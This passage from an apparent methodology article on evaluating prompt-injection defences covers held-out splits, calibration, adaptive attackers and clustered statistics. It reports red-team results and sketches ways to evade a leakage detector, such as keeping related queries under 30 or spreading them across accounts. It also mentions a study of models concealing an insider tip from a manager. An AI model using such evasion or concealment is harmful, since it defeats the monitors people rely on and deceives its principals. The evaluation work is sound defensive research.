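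In the ordinary split, 99.3% of the test sessions shared their fictional user, company and contacts with a training session. Holding out these details caused no detectable drop in any of 25 comparisons. New tasks made no detectable difference either, but new tools did. A neural network that reads the sequence of tools scored 0.936 with all the tool names visible and 0.674 with all of them hidden. A simpler detector that ignores tool names scored 0.830 in both cases. The neural network lost its lead with only about half the names hidden, so a company that chose it based on the ordinary split might find that it no longer beats the simpler detector after adding new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their trained detectors to another benchmark, all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

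*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that, on a different dataset, one detector's AUROC was much lower with new tasks (0.640) than with a random split (0.898). Different tasks in that dataset use different tools, so a detector can learn which tools go with which task. In Abbasi and colleagues' dataset, all tasks in a domain, such as banking, share the same tools. Evaluators therefore have to identify what a detector could recognise in the data and hold that out.

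Holding out everything at once is the hardest test, but it makes a failure difficult to explain. The move to another benchmark changed the tools, the software that produced the sessions, the construction of the attacks and the meaning of the labels all at once. The mail company could keep its 20 families of new tricks for the main claim and add a small separate set for every other change it expects. For example, it needs a calendar set now if it plans to give the agent a calendar next month.

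### Testing each family in turn

A single split is wasteful when there are few families. With six families, the company can choose two for development in 15 ways, and the result may depend heavily on which two it draws.

Leave-one-family-out testing uses every family. The evaluators build the defence on all families but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until each family has been left out once. Fomin uses the same method with datasets in place of families. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection and $D_i$ the part left out, the result for that part is

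$$\text{Result}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on everything except $D_i$. Grouped cross-validation is a cheaper version that leaves out several families at a time. The mail company could form five groups of six families, build five filters on 24 families each, and test each filter on the other six.

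With either method, all 30 families, instead of 20, contribute to the test result. If the 30 results were independent, the 12-point margin calculated earlier for one arm's success rate would shrink to about 10 points. The results aren't quite independent, because any two filters in a leave-one-family-out test share 28 of their 29 development families.

Both methods require an automatic procedure for building the defence, because a program can train a filter from scratch without the fake invoices, while an engineer who has read them can't forget them. The procedure must also choose thresholds and other settings again each time, without using the left-out family. The result describes how well the procedure works on new families, not how well one finished filter does. Since engineers tune the mail filter partly by hand, the company should keep its single split for the final judgement. It can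 use leave-one-family-out testing among the 10 development families to choose between automatically trained versions.

Closely related scenarios have to be held out together. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 12 kinds of malicious action by an agent but combines them into seven groups for testing. One group contains three ways of stealing data or credentials. If only one of these were held out at a time, the detector would have been developed on the other two.

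Few families also mean few observations, however many prompts they contain. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector on four attack families, leaving each out of both training and validation in turn. With about 2,000 test cases per family, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but it covers only four techniques. The harmless test prompts were also unseen, but they came from the same pool as those used in training, so the detector may still raise false alarms on other kinds of text.

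Each left-out part should contain both hostile and harmless examples. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat anything formatted like one of the malicious datasets as an attack. Testing on an entirely malicious dataset measures missed attacks but not false alarms. The mail company avoids this problem with its runs on harmless mail.

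### What only the development scenarios may influence

Several choices besides the filter can adapt to the held-out scenarios if the company makes them too late.

| Choice | What can go wrong if held-out results influence it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and rules for the filter and the agent | They fit these particular messages |
| Attack prompts and attack programs | The attacks look stronger than they would on new tasks |
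| Grader instructions and examples | The team corrects the errors that hurt its preferred arm and overlooks the rest |
| Decision thresholds | The cut-off suits these messages and no others |
| Smallest effect of interest and other margins | The team sets the bar just below the measured effect |
| Exclusion rules and estimates of $\rho$ | The team drops awkward scenarios or picks a convenient sample size |

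An attack program may still adapt its messages to a held-out scenario during the attack, within the attack budget, as a real attacker would. But the company shouldn't rewrite the program after seeing where it failed on the held-out scenarios.

Decision thresholds often need their own scenarios. Suppose the filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a threshold. It probably scores its training messages more accurately than new ones, because it has adapted to them. Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Their neural network then caught only 68% of the attacks in the test data, even though the test used familiar tools.

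The usual remedy is a calibration set, which evaluators use only to set thresholds or adjust scores. The mail company could tune the filter on seven of its development families and set the threshold on the other three. It can do without a calibration set if it has no threshold to set. If three families are too few for a stable threshold, it can use grouped cross-validation to set one instead.

A threshold chosen on a calibration set may not work well in new domains. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised false alarms on 50% to 72% of harmless sessions in new domains, compared with 12% to 32% in familiar ones. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain lowered the average false-alarm rate only to between 22% and 31%.

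Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used several separate sets in *From Detection to Decision* because their system makes more than one decision. A fast detector, called the gate, estimates the probability that a message is an attack. The system then allows the message, blocks it, or passes it to a slower reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5.

| Set | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt development | 1,000 | Choose one of three prompts for the reviewer |
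| Gate calibration | 2,000 | Adjust the gate's probabilities and set its limits for allowing and blocking |
| Reviewer calibration | 1,000 | Adjust the reviewer's probabilities and set its threshold |
| Feasibility | 1,000 | Check that the procedure works |
| Confirmatory | 47,611 | Measure the results with everything frozen |

Lan and colleagues adjusted the probabilities with temperature scaling, which converts a probability $p$ into log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides them by a number $T$, and converts the result back. They used the calibration set to determine $T$, which was 1.591 for the reviewer, so a claimed probability of 95% became about 86%. The adjustment doesn't change how the messages rank by probability, so it makes a model less overconfident but no better at telling attacks from harmless text.

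The separation also kept Lan and colleagues from recommending a setting they had found by looking at the confirmatory answers. On the confirmatory set, the share of missed attacks first fell to 1% when the gate passed about 92% of all messages to the reviewer. Lan and colleagues report this only as a description of the data. Anyone who adopted it as a setting would need new data to learn how well it works.

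The settings were still poor despite the careful separation. The reviewer's threshold caught every attack in its calibration set but also flagged 98.6% of the harmless messages there. When the whole system missed 1% of attacks, it blocked 41% to 46% of harmless messages, depending on the gate. A threshold that must catch every attack depends on the lowest-scoring attack, so a few odd examples can push it low enough to flag most harmless messages.

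Lan and colleagues also give no confidence intervals and concede that some examples may depend on one another. About three quarters of the confirmatory examples come from a single benchmark. The calibration and confirmatory sets share no examples, but related examples could still appear in both. For the mail filter, the company should assign whole families to calibration, as it does for the main split.

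Development scenarios can also help set the smallest effect of interest. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied agents that check records, such as reports of software vulnerabilities, against an organisation's requirements. Their system rejects any conclusion that the agent's recorded checks don't justify. They wanted to know whether the agents would reach better conclusions if the system also suggested what to check next. They created 120 task families and used 48 for development, 12 for validation and 60 for the final test.

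On development tasks, an ideal planner that knew which checks would pay off scored 30.79 points more, out of 100, than an agent without suggestions. Khosravi and Huo decided that suggestions should achieve at least a fifth of this gap, and never less than 5 points:

$$\delta = \max(5.0,\; 0.2 \times 30.79) = 6.16$$

They froze this margin before scoring any confirmatory result. On 480 held-out tasks, the suggestions raised the average score from 30.1 to 45.5, a gain well above the margin. They treated task families as the independent units in their tests, since tasks in a family share the same request, possible conclusions and requirements.

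The development data also showed that if the suggestions had no effect, an equivalence test would have only a 70.8% chance of confirming this. That was below the 80% minimum Khosravi and Huo had registered, so, following a rule they had set in advance, they made no claim of equivalence.

A fifth of the gap is an arbitrary share, and the margin would have been different with other development families. The mail company's 5-point minimum is better justified because it is based on the filter's cost. Khosravi and Huo's method is more useful when nobody can say how much an improvement is worth.

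They recorded in their deviation log that they queued the confirmatory runs behind the development pilot, so the final test was ready to start before they had set the margin. They state that they computed no confirmatory result until they had frozen the margin. The mail company could make the same assurance easier to check if whoever keeps the held-out scenarios released them only after receiving the hash of the finished plan.

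## What does a result on held-out scenarios show?

In CAISI's test on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The test used held-out tasks to judge attacks instead of a defence, but in both cases a result on unseen scenarios supports a claim about new scenarios only if the new scenarios differ from the old ones in no more ways than the test scenarios did.

### What carried over in CAISI's test

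CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AISI attacked an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. AgentDojo has four environments, called Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. The red teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and measured the 81% on other Workspace tasks.

Since the split was random, the held-out tasks differed from the others only by chance. The 81% therefore shows that the attack didn't depend on details of the tasks the red teamers had worked with. It doesn't show that the attack works with other tools, because all Workspace tasks use the same set of tools. NIST describes only the user tasks as held out, so the attacker's goals were probably the same in both sets of tasks.

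CAISI next tried the attacks in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments, which have their own tools and tasks, and the attacks succeeded there too. NIST takes this as a sign that real attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking. This is much better evidence that the attacks generalize than the first step provided, although all four environments come from one benchmark. Neither step tested another model, so the attacks may still fail against a different agent, and the 81% is weak evidence about models released since 2024.

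### How much ordinary splits flatter a detector

In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of prompt-injection detectors, Biswas (2026) cites Fomin's work as evidence that standard splits inflate the detectors' scores. Fomin trained detectors on a language model's activations, the numbers its network computes while reading a prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on test sets from the same sources as the training data, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time. The detector ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and in 8.8% when whole datasets were left out, about 22 times as often.

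Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. The gap for a particular dataset is hard to predict. The detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none, though both had scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation.

One likely reason is that the detectors recognise where a prompt comes from. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts, the AUROC hardly changed, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Some of the drop may come from kinds of attack that were missing from the detector's training data. The 0.912 also pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, whose scales may differ slightly. Pooling can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy on single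 datasets fell too, in one case from 99.5% to 79.4%.

Biswas tested three public detectors without retraining them. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection would raise an alarm, and kept it fixed for other kinds of text. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors did especially badly on documents whose hidden instructions look harmless in themselves, such as an order to translate the answer. Even after the threshold was reset for these documents, the detectors missed at least 68% of the attacks.

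An ordinary split can also favour the wrong detector. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that transformer models, which read words in context, did best on the ordinary test set, but a simple detector based on word patterns was unexpectedly competitive on a harder set of injections.

### A score of 99.98% on unseen attack families

Leaving out whole families doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions over many queries. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks in left-out families, and its only misses came from one of the four families.

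AdvGuard's design suggests an explanation. It compares each new query with earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. Related queries gradually form a network. A classifier assesses this network by its shape and the strength of its links, without using the text of the queries.

All four families generate many related queries, for example by paraphrasing a request or repeatedly mutating it. They may therefore produce similar networks even if their wording is completely different. If so, the left-out family is hardly new to the classifier. This pattern is real, and AdvGuard can use it for as long as attackers work this way. The AdvGuard paper concedes that the method may be less sensitive to heavily disguised queries in varied styles.

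The harmless prompts may also have made the test easier, since they came from the same pool as the training prompts. In the developers' main experiments, many harmless prompts are unrelated items from public collections, such as school mathematics problems and film reviews. If the same is true here, the classifier could score well by flagging any series of similar queries as an attack, including one from a user who asks for six versions of a cover letter.

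AdvGuard did worse in its developers' more realistic tests than on unseen families. When they hid attack queries among nine times as many harmless ones, it caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attacks and raised false alarms on up to 3.4% of the harmless queries. When they mixed attacks with real conversations from the WildChat collection, it caught 98% of the attacks, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. These results are still good, but unseen families should be harder for a detector than ordinary mixed traffic, so the family test was probably easier in some other way. One difference is that it used ready-made networks, half of them attacks.

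Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the datasets share a methodology, and that may have happened here. A harder test of AdvGuard would leave out a source of harmless queries along with each attack family, and include people who repeatedly reword the same legitimate request.

### Why a held-out set wears out

A held-out set can lose its value as a test even if developers use only the scores from it. If the mail company replaces filter 1.4 with version 1.5 because the new version scores higher on the 20 held-out families, the company has used those families for tuning.

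The exaggeration grows with the number of versions the company tries. Suppose the filter's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between families. With 20 families, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2 points. The company tries ten versions, each of which truly lowers the attack success rate by 4 points. If their errors are independent, the version that scores best will on average look 1.54 standard errors, or 3.4 points, better than it is. The company would then report a reduction of 7.4 points and conclude that the filter meets its 5-point minimum. Similar versions share much of their error, so the real exaggeration would probably be smaller.

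It can also be larger, because engineers combine what seemed to work as well as picking the best version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case in which a contestant learns nothing about the task. The contestant submits random answers to a yes-or-no test, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 1,000 questions and 100 random submissions, the vote would get about 57% of the test questions right, and 50% of any other questions.

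### Two ways to make a held-out set last longer

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes putting a program between the analysts and the held-out data. When the analysts ask for a score, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, which the analysts already know. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the comparison, so that the analysts can't work out the exact gap from its answers.

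Analysts who haven't overfitted learn almost nothing about the held-out data and can ask many more questions. Each time the program detects a gap, it uses part of a fixed budget, and the held-out set can't be used further once the budget runs out. In a simulation with random labels, where no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy, ordinary reuse of a held-out set produced apparent accuracies above 60%. When the set was accessed through the program, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

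This works for large datasets but would hardly help the mail company. With the same spread of 10 points, the difference between the average over 10 development families and the average over 20 held-out families would have a standard error of 3.9 points. The threshold would have to be larger than that, so the program would hide effects of about the size the company cares about.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is designed for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. The contestant with the random answers therefore no longer learns which guesses were slightly better than chance. For $k$ submissions and $n$ independent test cases, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of

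$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so a thousand submissions do little more harm than a hundred. The number of test cases matters far more. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 cases, the expression is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 10 submissions and 20 families it is 0.64, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. These values are for the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. The guarantee also covers only the best score so far, so the company can't use the Ladder to find out how much worse a particular filter is.

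Both methods assume the test cases are independent, and neither helps if an engineer reads the held-out messages. With only 20 families, the company would do better to use the held-out set once. It can then move those families to the development set and write new ones for the next version.

Dziemian and colleagues plan something similar for Gray Swan's competition, with new scenarios designed for each round. They have published the test software but withhold most of the attack texts, and they run the full benchmark for others on request. They also give each participating developer all the attacks made against its own models, to help it improve them. That is a sensible use of the data, but if the developer trains on those attacks, its next model's score on them is no longer a held-out result.

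### Test data that developers never see

Another solution is for an outside organisation to keep the data and run the tests, so that developers never have the data to train on. NIST started such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Researchers contribute unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

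AITE doesn't yet help security evaluators directly. It started with three tests and the results of a single model. NIST's *FAQs* list the tests' subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, none of which involves attacks on AI systems. NIST also cautions against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

Tests of harmful capabilities are starting to use held-out questions too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said models overfit to widely distributed tests, so it was important to hold the data out.

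Keeping test data secret prevents memorisation, but a developer who submits successive versions of a model can still use the published scores to gradually tune it to the hidden tests, much like the mail company with its ten filters. Secrecy is also difficult when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send every test prompt there. The mail company would have this problem if its filter used another company's model.

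### Fixed scenarios and attackers who adapt

Even a fresh, secret and varied held-out set may not show how well a system withstands attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who meets a filter, for example, looks for messages that get past it. This limitation matters particularly in security because in most other fields the test cases don't change in response to the system under test.

Let $a_0$ be the attack used in the test, $s$ a scenario drawn from the population of interest, and $A$ all the attacks that an attacker could develop within the budget, including $a_0$. A fixed test estimates the first of these rates, while the company may need to know the second:

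$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_s[\text{success}(a_0, s)] \qquad R_{\text{adaptive}} = \max_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{E}_s[\text{success}(a, s)]$$

The highest success rate an attacker could achieve can't be lower than the rate for the strongest existing attack, but it can be far higher. Adding held-out scenarios makes the estimate of the existing attack's rate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the highest achievable rate. In CAISI's test, 11% was a fair measurement of the strongest existing attack but a very poor guide to what new attacks could achieve.

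Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%, and Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) that used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve recent defences. Fomin says that holding out datasets doesn't test a detector against adaptive attackers. A detector could score the same on old and new datasets and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

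Even an unsophisticated attacker can get past a detector. Biswas had a small language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary-looking text, four times each, and kept the version of each that the detector rated least suspicious. The detector missed close to 100% of these. Some rewrites were so mild that the target model no longer followed them, so reporting only how many got past the detector would overstate the danger here. Biswas therefore counted separately the rewrites that still worked.

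### How to freeze an attacker who adapts

Biswas's rewriter also shows that a reproducible test can include an adaptive attacker. The messages could change, but Biswas fixed the rewriting model, its instructions, its settings and the number of attempts.

The mail company can do this with its existing split.

1. Freeze the filter.

2. Let red teamers attack the filtered agent on the 10 development families. They should know how the filter works and build a program that automates what they learn.

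3. Give them the same time to build a program against the agent without the filter. A program designed only for the unfiltered agent might fail against the filter simply because nobody had adapted it.

4. Freeze both programs, including the attacking model, its instructions, the feedback it receives and the attempts allowed per scenario.

5. Run each program unchanged on the 20 held-out families, in the arm it was built for.

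The company should also reset the program's memory before each new family. If the program still has a record that a certain phrase defeated the filter in the first family, it will do better in the later ones. The results would then depend on the order of the families, and the families would no longer be independent observations. To study an attacker who learns over time, a company needs many separate sequences of families.

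CAISI's test is a simpler version of this design that uses finished attacks instead of a program. Unlike a finished attack, a frozen program can adapt to each new scenario, as a human attacker would.

A defence can stop attacks that adapt to the model's answers and still fail against attacks designed to evade it. AdvGuard's developers tested it against two programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, that change their queries in response to the model's answers. These programs recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. This is much stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of queries would give, but the developers used the programs' published versions, which were not designed to evade AdvGuard.

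AdvGuard analyses a network of related queries only once it contains 30, and before that it relies on a detector that judges each query separately. That detector alone caught 69% of the attack queries in tests with conversations and at least 95% in tests with other collections. An attacker who knew the design could try to keep each group of related queries below 30 or spread them over several accounts, though the developers exclude the use of several accounts from their threat model. They argue that such tactics would make attacks more expensive and less efficient. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A red team could test the tactics on development families before running the frozen program on a new family.

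Suppose the mail company's two programs succeed in 55% of held-out runs without the filter and 53% with it. The filter's 6-point benefit against fixed messages could still be real, and it would be useful if most hostile mail comes from people who never study the filter. But the company couldn't claim the same benefit against attackers who study it. Even if the program had failed in every filtered run, a more skilled red team might succeed.

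The result also applies only to the versions of the attack program and the filter that were tested. If the engineers read the successful attacks and fix the filter, the old program will probably do worse against the new version, but so would any attack the engineers had seen. The company then has to let the red team adapt its program again and test it on families that neither side has used.

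## How are intervals and tests calculated when scenarios are related?

When both arms are complete, the mail company has 2,400 results from 20 families. It needs an interval for the filter's effect that treats the families as the independent units. The simplest valid method is to reduce each family to one number and analyse those numbers.

### One number per family

A smaller version of the experiment, with eight families and 60 runs per arm in each, shows the calculation.

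| Family | Attack success without filter | With filter | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| B | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| C | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| D | 45% | 20% | 25 |
| E | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| F | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| G | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| H | 15% | 20% | −5 |
| Mean | 40% | 22.5% | 17.5 |

The company treats the eight reductions as its whole dataset. Their standard deviation is 17.1 points, so the standard error of the mean is $17.1/\sqrt{8}$, or 6.05 points. Eight values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96. This multiplier comes from the t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families. The interval runs from 3.2 to 31.8 points. Treating the 480 runs in each arm as independent would give an interval of 11.7 to 23.3 points, less than half as wide.

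This method works however closely the runs in a family resemble each other. The company doesn't need to estimate the intra-cluster correlation or the design effect, because the spread of the eight reductions already reflects both. It only has to assume that the families are independent and that their reductions roughly follow a bell curve.

In the full experiment, the filter lowered the success rate from 30% to 24%. If the reductions in the 20 families have a standard deviation of 10 points, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points and the p-value is about 0.015, not 0.001. The company can still conclude that the filter helps, but the true reduction could be well below the company's 5-point minimum.

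### The clustered standard error

Analysts can also calculate the uncertainty from the individual runs, which is convenient when families differ in size. For the success rate in one arm, Miller gives the clustered standard error as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}}$$

$n$ is the number of runs in the arm, and $SE_{\text{naive}}$ is the standard error for independent runs. The term $e_{i,c}$ is the result of run $i$ in cluster $c$ (1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if it fails) minus the average of all the results. The double sum adds the products $e_{i,c}e_{j,c}$ for every pair of different runs $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster. A product is positive if the attack succeeds in both runs or fails in both, and negative otherwise. When runs in a cluster are no more alike than other runs, the products roughly cancel, leaving the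 naive standard error.

In the arm without the filter, the naive standard error is 2.2 points and the clustered standard error is 6.7 points, about three times as large. Miller found ratios of clustered to naive standard errors between 1.10 and 3.05 on real tests of Anthropic models.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
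| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Cluster size explains part of the difference, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

### Pairing the arms

Both arms of the mail experiment use the same families, and a trick that works well without the filter tends to work relatively well with it. Analysing the differences within families removes this shared variation. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two arms and $r$ is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the difference is

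$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

For the eight families, the standard errors are 7.2 and 1.3 points and the correlation is 0.88. The paired standard error is therefore 6.05 points, compared with 7.3 if the company ignored the pairing. The gain is larger when both arms vary equally. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing would then halve the variance. (Miller gives a third for this case, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

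For data from individual runs, Miller combines pairing and clustering in one formula:

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar{d})(d_{j,c}-\bar{d})}$$

Here, $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between the arms on item $i$ of cluster $c$, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $n$ is now the number of matched items. The third run of a prompt without the filter has no natural partner among the runs with it, but the company can match runs within a family in any order because only each family's total affects the result.

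For the eight families, this formula gives 5.66 points instead of 6.05 because it divides by the number of families rather than by one less, as the ordinary standard deviation does. Multiplying by $\sqrt{8/7}$ removes the difference. The correction is negligible with hundreds of clusters, as in Miller's tests.

Accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. Miller gives an invented example in which two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. If all 2,500 questions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be 0.4 to 5.0 points, and the second model would appear better. The paired, clustered interval is −0.7 to 6.1 points, which includes zero, so the models may be equally good.

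Checking whether the two arms' separate intervals overlap cannot replace this calculation. In the eight families, the separate intervals overlap (23% to 57% without the filter and 19% to 26% with it), but the paired interval for the reduction excludes zero.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. In a cluster bootstrap, the units drawn are whole families.

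1. List the $k$ families, each with all its results from both arms.

2. Draw $k$ families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.

3. Keep every scenario, wording and run of each family drawn, in both arms. A family drawn twice counts twice.

4. Recompute the result, such as the reduction in attack success.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for instance 10,000.

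6. Sort the recomputed results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

For the eight families, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 6 to 29 points. The t interval of 3.2 to 31.8 is safer, because bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few clusters. Using the same draw for both arms preserves the pairing, whereas separate draws would raise the standard error from 5.7 to 6.8 points. Drawing single runs instead of families would be much worse, because it would reproduce the naive interval.

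Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Bootstrapping is more useful for results without a convenient formula, such as the share of scenarios broken within five attempts, or a ratio whose denominator changes from sample to sample.

### A bootstrap of 20 scam families

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models protect a user who is looking for a flat and corresponding with a scammer. They wrote 20 scenario families, each built around one fictional rental. Each family has one legitimate version and four kinds of scam, all written in three styles, which makes 15 conversations. A model was counted as protecting the user if it advised checking a claim, gave a warning or told the user to stop.

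Xu and colleagues computed their intervals with a cluster bootstrap of 10,000 draws, using the same draws for every model. The last column below shows what the 240 scam conversations would give if they were independent.

| Model | Scams with an intervention | 95% interval, drawing families | 95% interval, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 13.3% to 37.1% | 18.8% to 29.6% |
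| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% to 55.4% | 43.7% to 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 44.6% to 66.7% | 49.1% to 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 92.5% to 99.2% | 93.8% to 98.7% |

The interval is more than twice as wide as the naive one for Llama but slightly narrower for GPT-4.1-mini, so clustering doesn't always add uncertainty. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in all 60 scams that redirected the user to an unauthorised payment or application channel, but in only 60 of the other 180. Every family contains the same mix of scams, so the number of interventions varied less between families than it would between random groups of twelve conversations.

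The shared draws also allow paired comparisons. Claude identified the fraudulent part of the arrangement in 81.3% of scams when it saw the conversation turn by turn, and in 63.3% when it saw the whole transcript at once. The interval for this difference is 11.7 to 24.2 points, a margin of about 6 points either way. Combining the two rates' separate intervals as if they were unrelated would give a margin of about 9 points.

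Xu and colleagues write that their intervals describe variation across the families they constructed and "should not be interpreted as population-level deployment guarantees". For example, the interval from their housing test did not hold in their smaller test with job-search scams. Claude intervened needlessly in 1.7% of legitimate housing conversations, with an interval of 0% to 5.0%, but in 85% of legitimate job-search conversations. There were only 20 legitimate job-search conversations, but chance can't explain a gap of that size.

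Even within housing, the 20 families may not be fully independent, because they involve only 12 fictional organisations. Three of the families share the same student-housing operator. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with each family left out in turn, and Claude's intervention rate stayed high each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single family, but it could still depend on a feature all the families share. Redoing the bootstrap with the 12 organisations as clusters would be useful.

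### Keeping all the questions about a scenario together

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also draws whole scenarios. In one experiment, two open models play a trading agent that has used an insider tip, and the agent's manager then asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured the probability each model gave to the concealing answer. Each scenario had several paraphrased questions, some reversed so that "no" was the honest answer. The questions in a scenario share a situation and a model state, so Shkolnikov kept them together and drew paired conditions jointly.

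The models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Gemma's figure is the average of a 59-point effect for positively worded questions and an 8-point effect for negatively worded ones. The bootstrap redraws scenarios but always keeps the same questions, so its intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of wording. Shkolnikov therefore warns against quoting the average without the two separate figures. The mail company bootstrap has the same limitation, since it keeps the four wordings of every scenario.

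### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test gives a p-value without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. Its null hypothesis is that the filter makes no difference. If so, the labels "with filter" and "without filter" are interchangeable within each family, and a reduction of 40 points could just as easily have been an increase of 40.

Eight families allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations of plus and minus signs. The company calculates the mean for each combination and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed mean of 17.5. The eight reductions add up to 140, and their absolute values add up to 150. A total of 140 or more is therefore possible only if every family is positive or just one of the two 5-point families is negative, which makes three possibilities. Family G has a reduction of 0, so flipping its sign changes nothing and doubles the count to six. Another six combinations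 give −140 or less, so the p-value is $12/256$, or 0.047.

An ordinary t-test on the same reductions gives a p-value of 0.023, and a test that treats the runs as independent gives less than one in 100 million. The sign-flip and t-tests are both defensible, so the company should name one in its plan. At a threshold of 0.01, for example, neither would show a significant reduction, but the test that assumes independence would appear to show one.

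The company can also test its 5-point minimum by subtracting 5 from every reduction before flipping the signs. Of the 256 combinations, 28 are at least as extreme as the data, which gives a p-value of 0.11, so the results from the eight families don't rule out a uniform benefit of only 5 points.

The sign-flip test also assumes that, if the filter's average effect is zero, its effects across families are symmetrical around zero. That assumption could be wrong if the filter helps a little in most families and does great harm in a few. The test could then reject the hypothesis of zero average effect too often or too rarely.

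### Clustering in two directions

None of these calculations works unchanged for a crossed design such as AgentDojo's, because clustering by user task ignores shared attacker goals and clustering by goal ignores shared tasks. Two-way clustering combines the two variances:

$$V_{\text{two-way}} = V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{goal}} - V_{\text{pair}}$$

$V_{\text{task}}$ is the squared standard error with user tasks as clusters, and $V_{\text{goal}}$ is the same with attacker goals as clusters. Both include the variation of each task-goal pair, so the formula subtracts it once, as $V_{\text{pair}}$. If the evaluator runs every pair several times, the runs of each pair form one cluster in $V_{\text{pair}}$.

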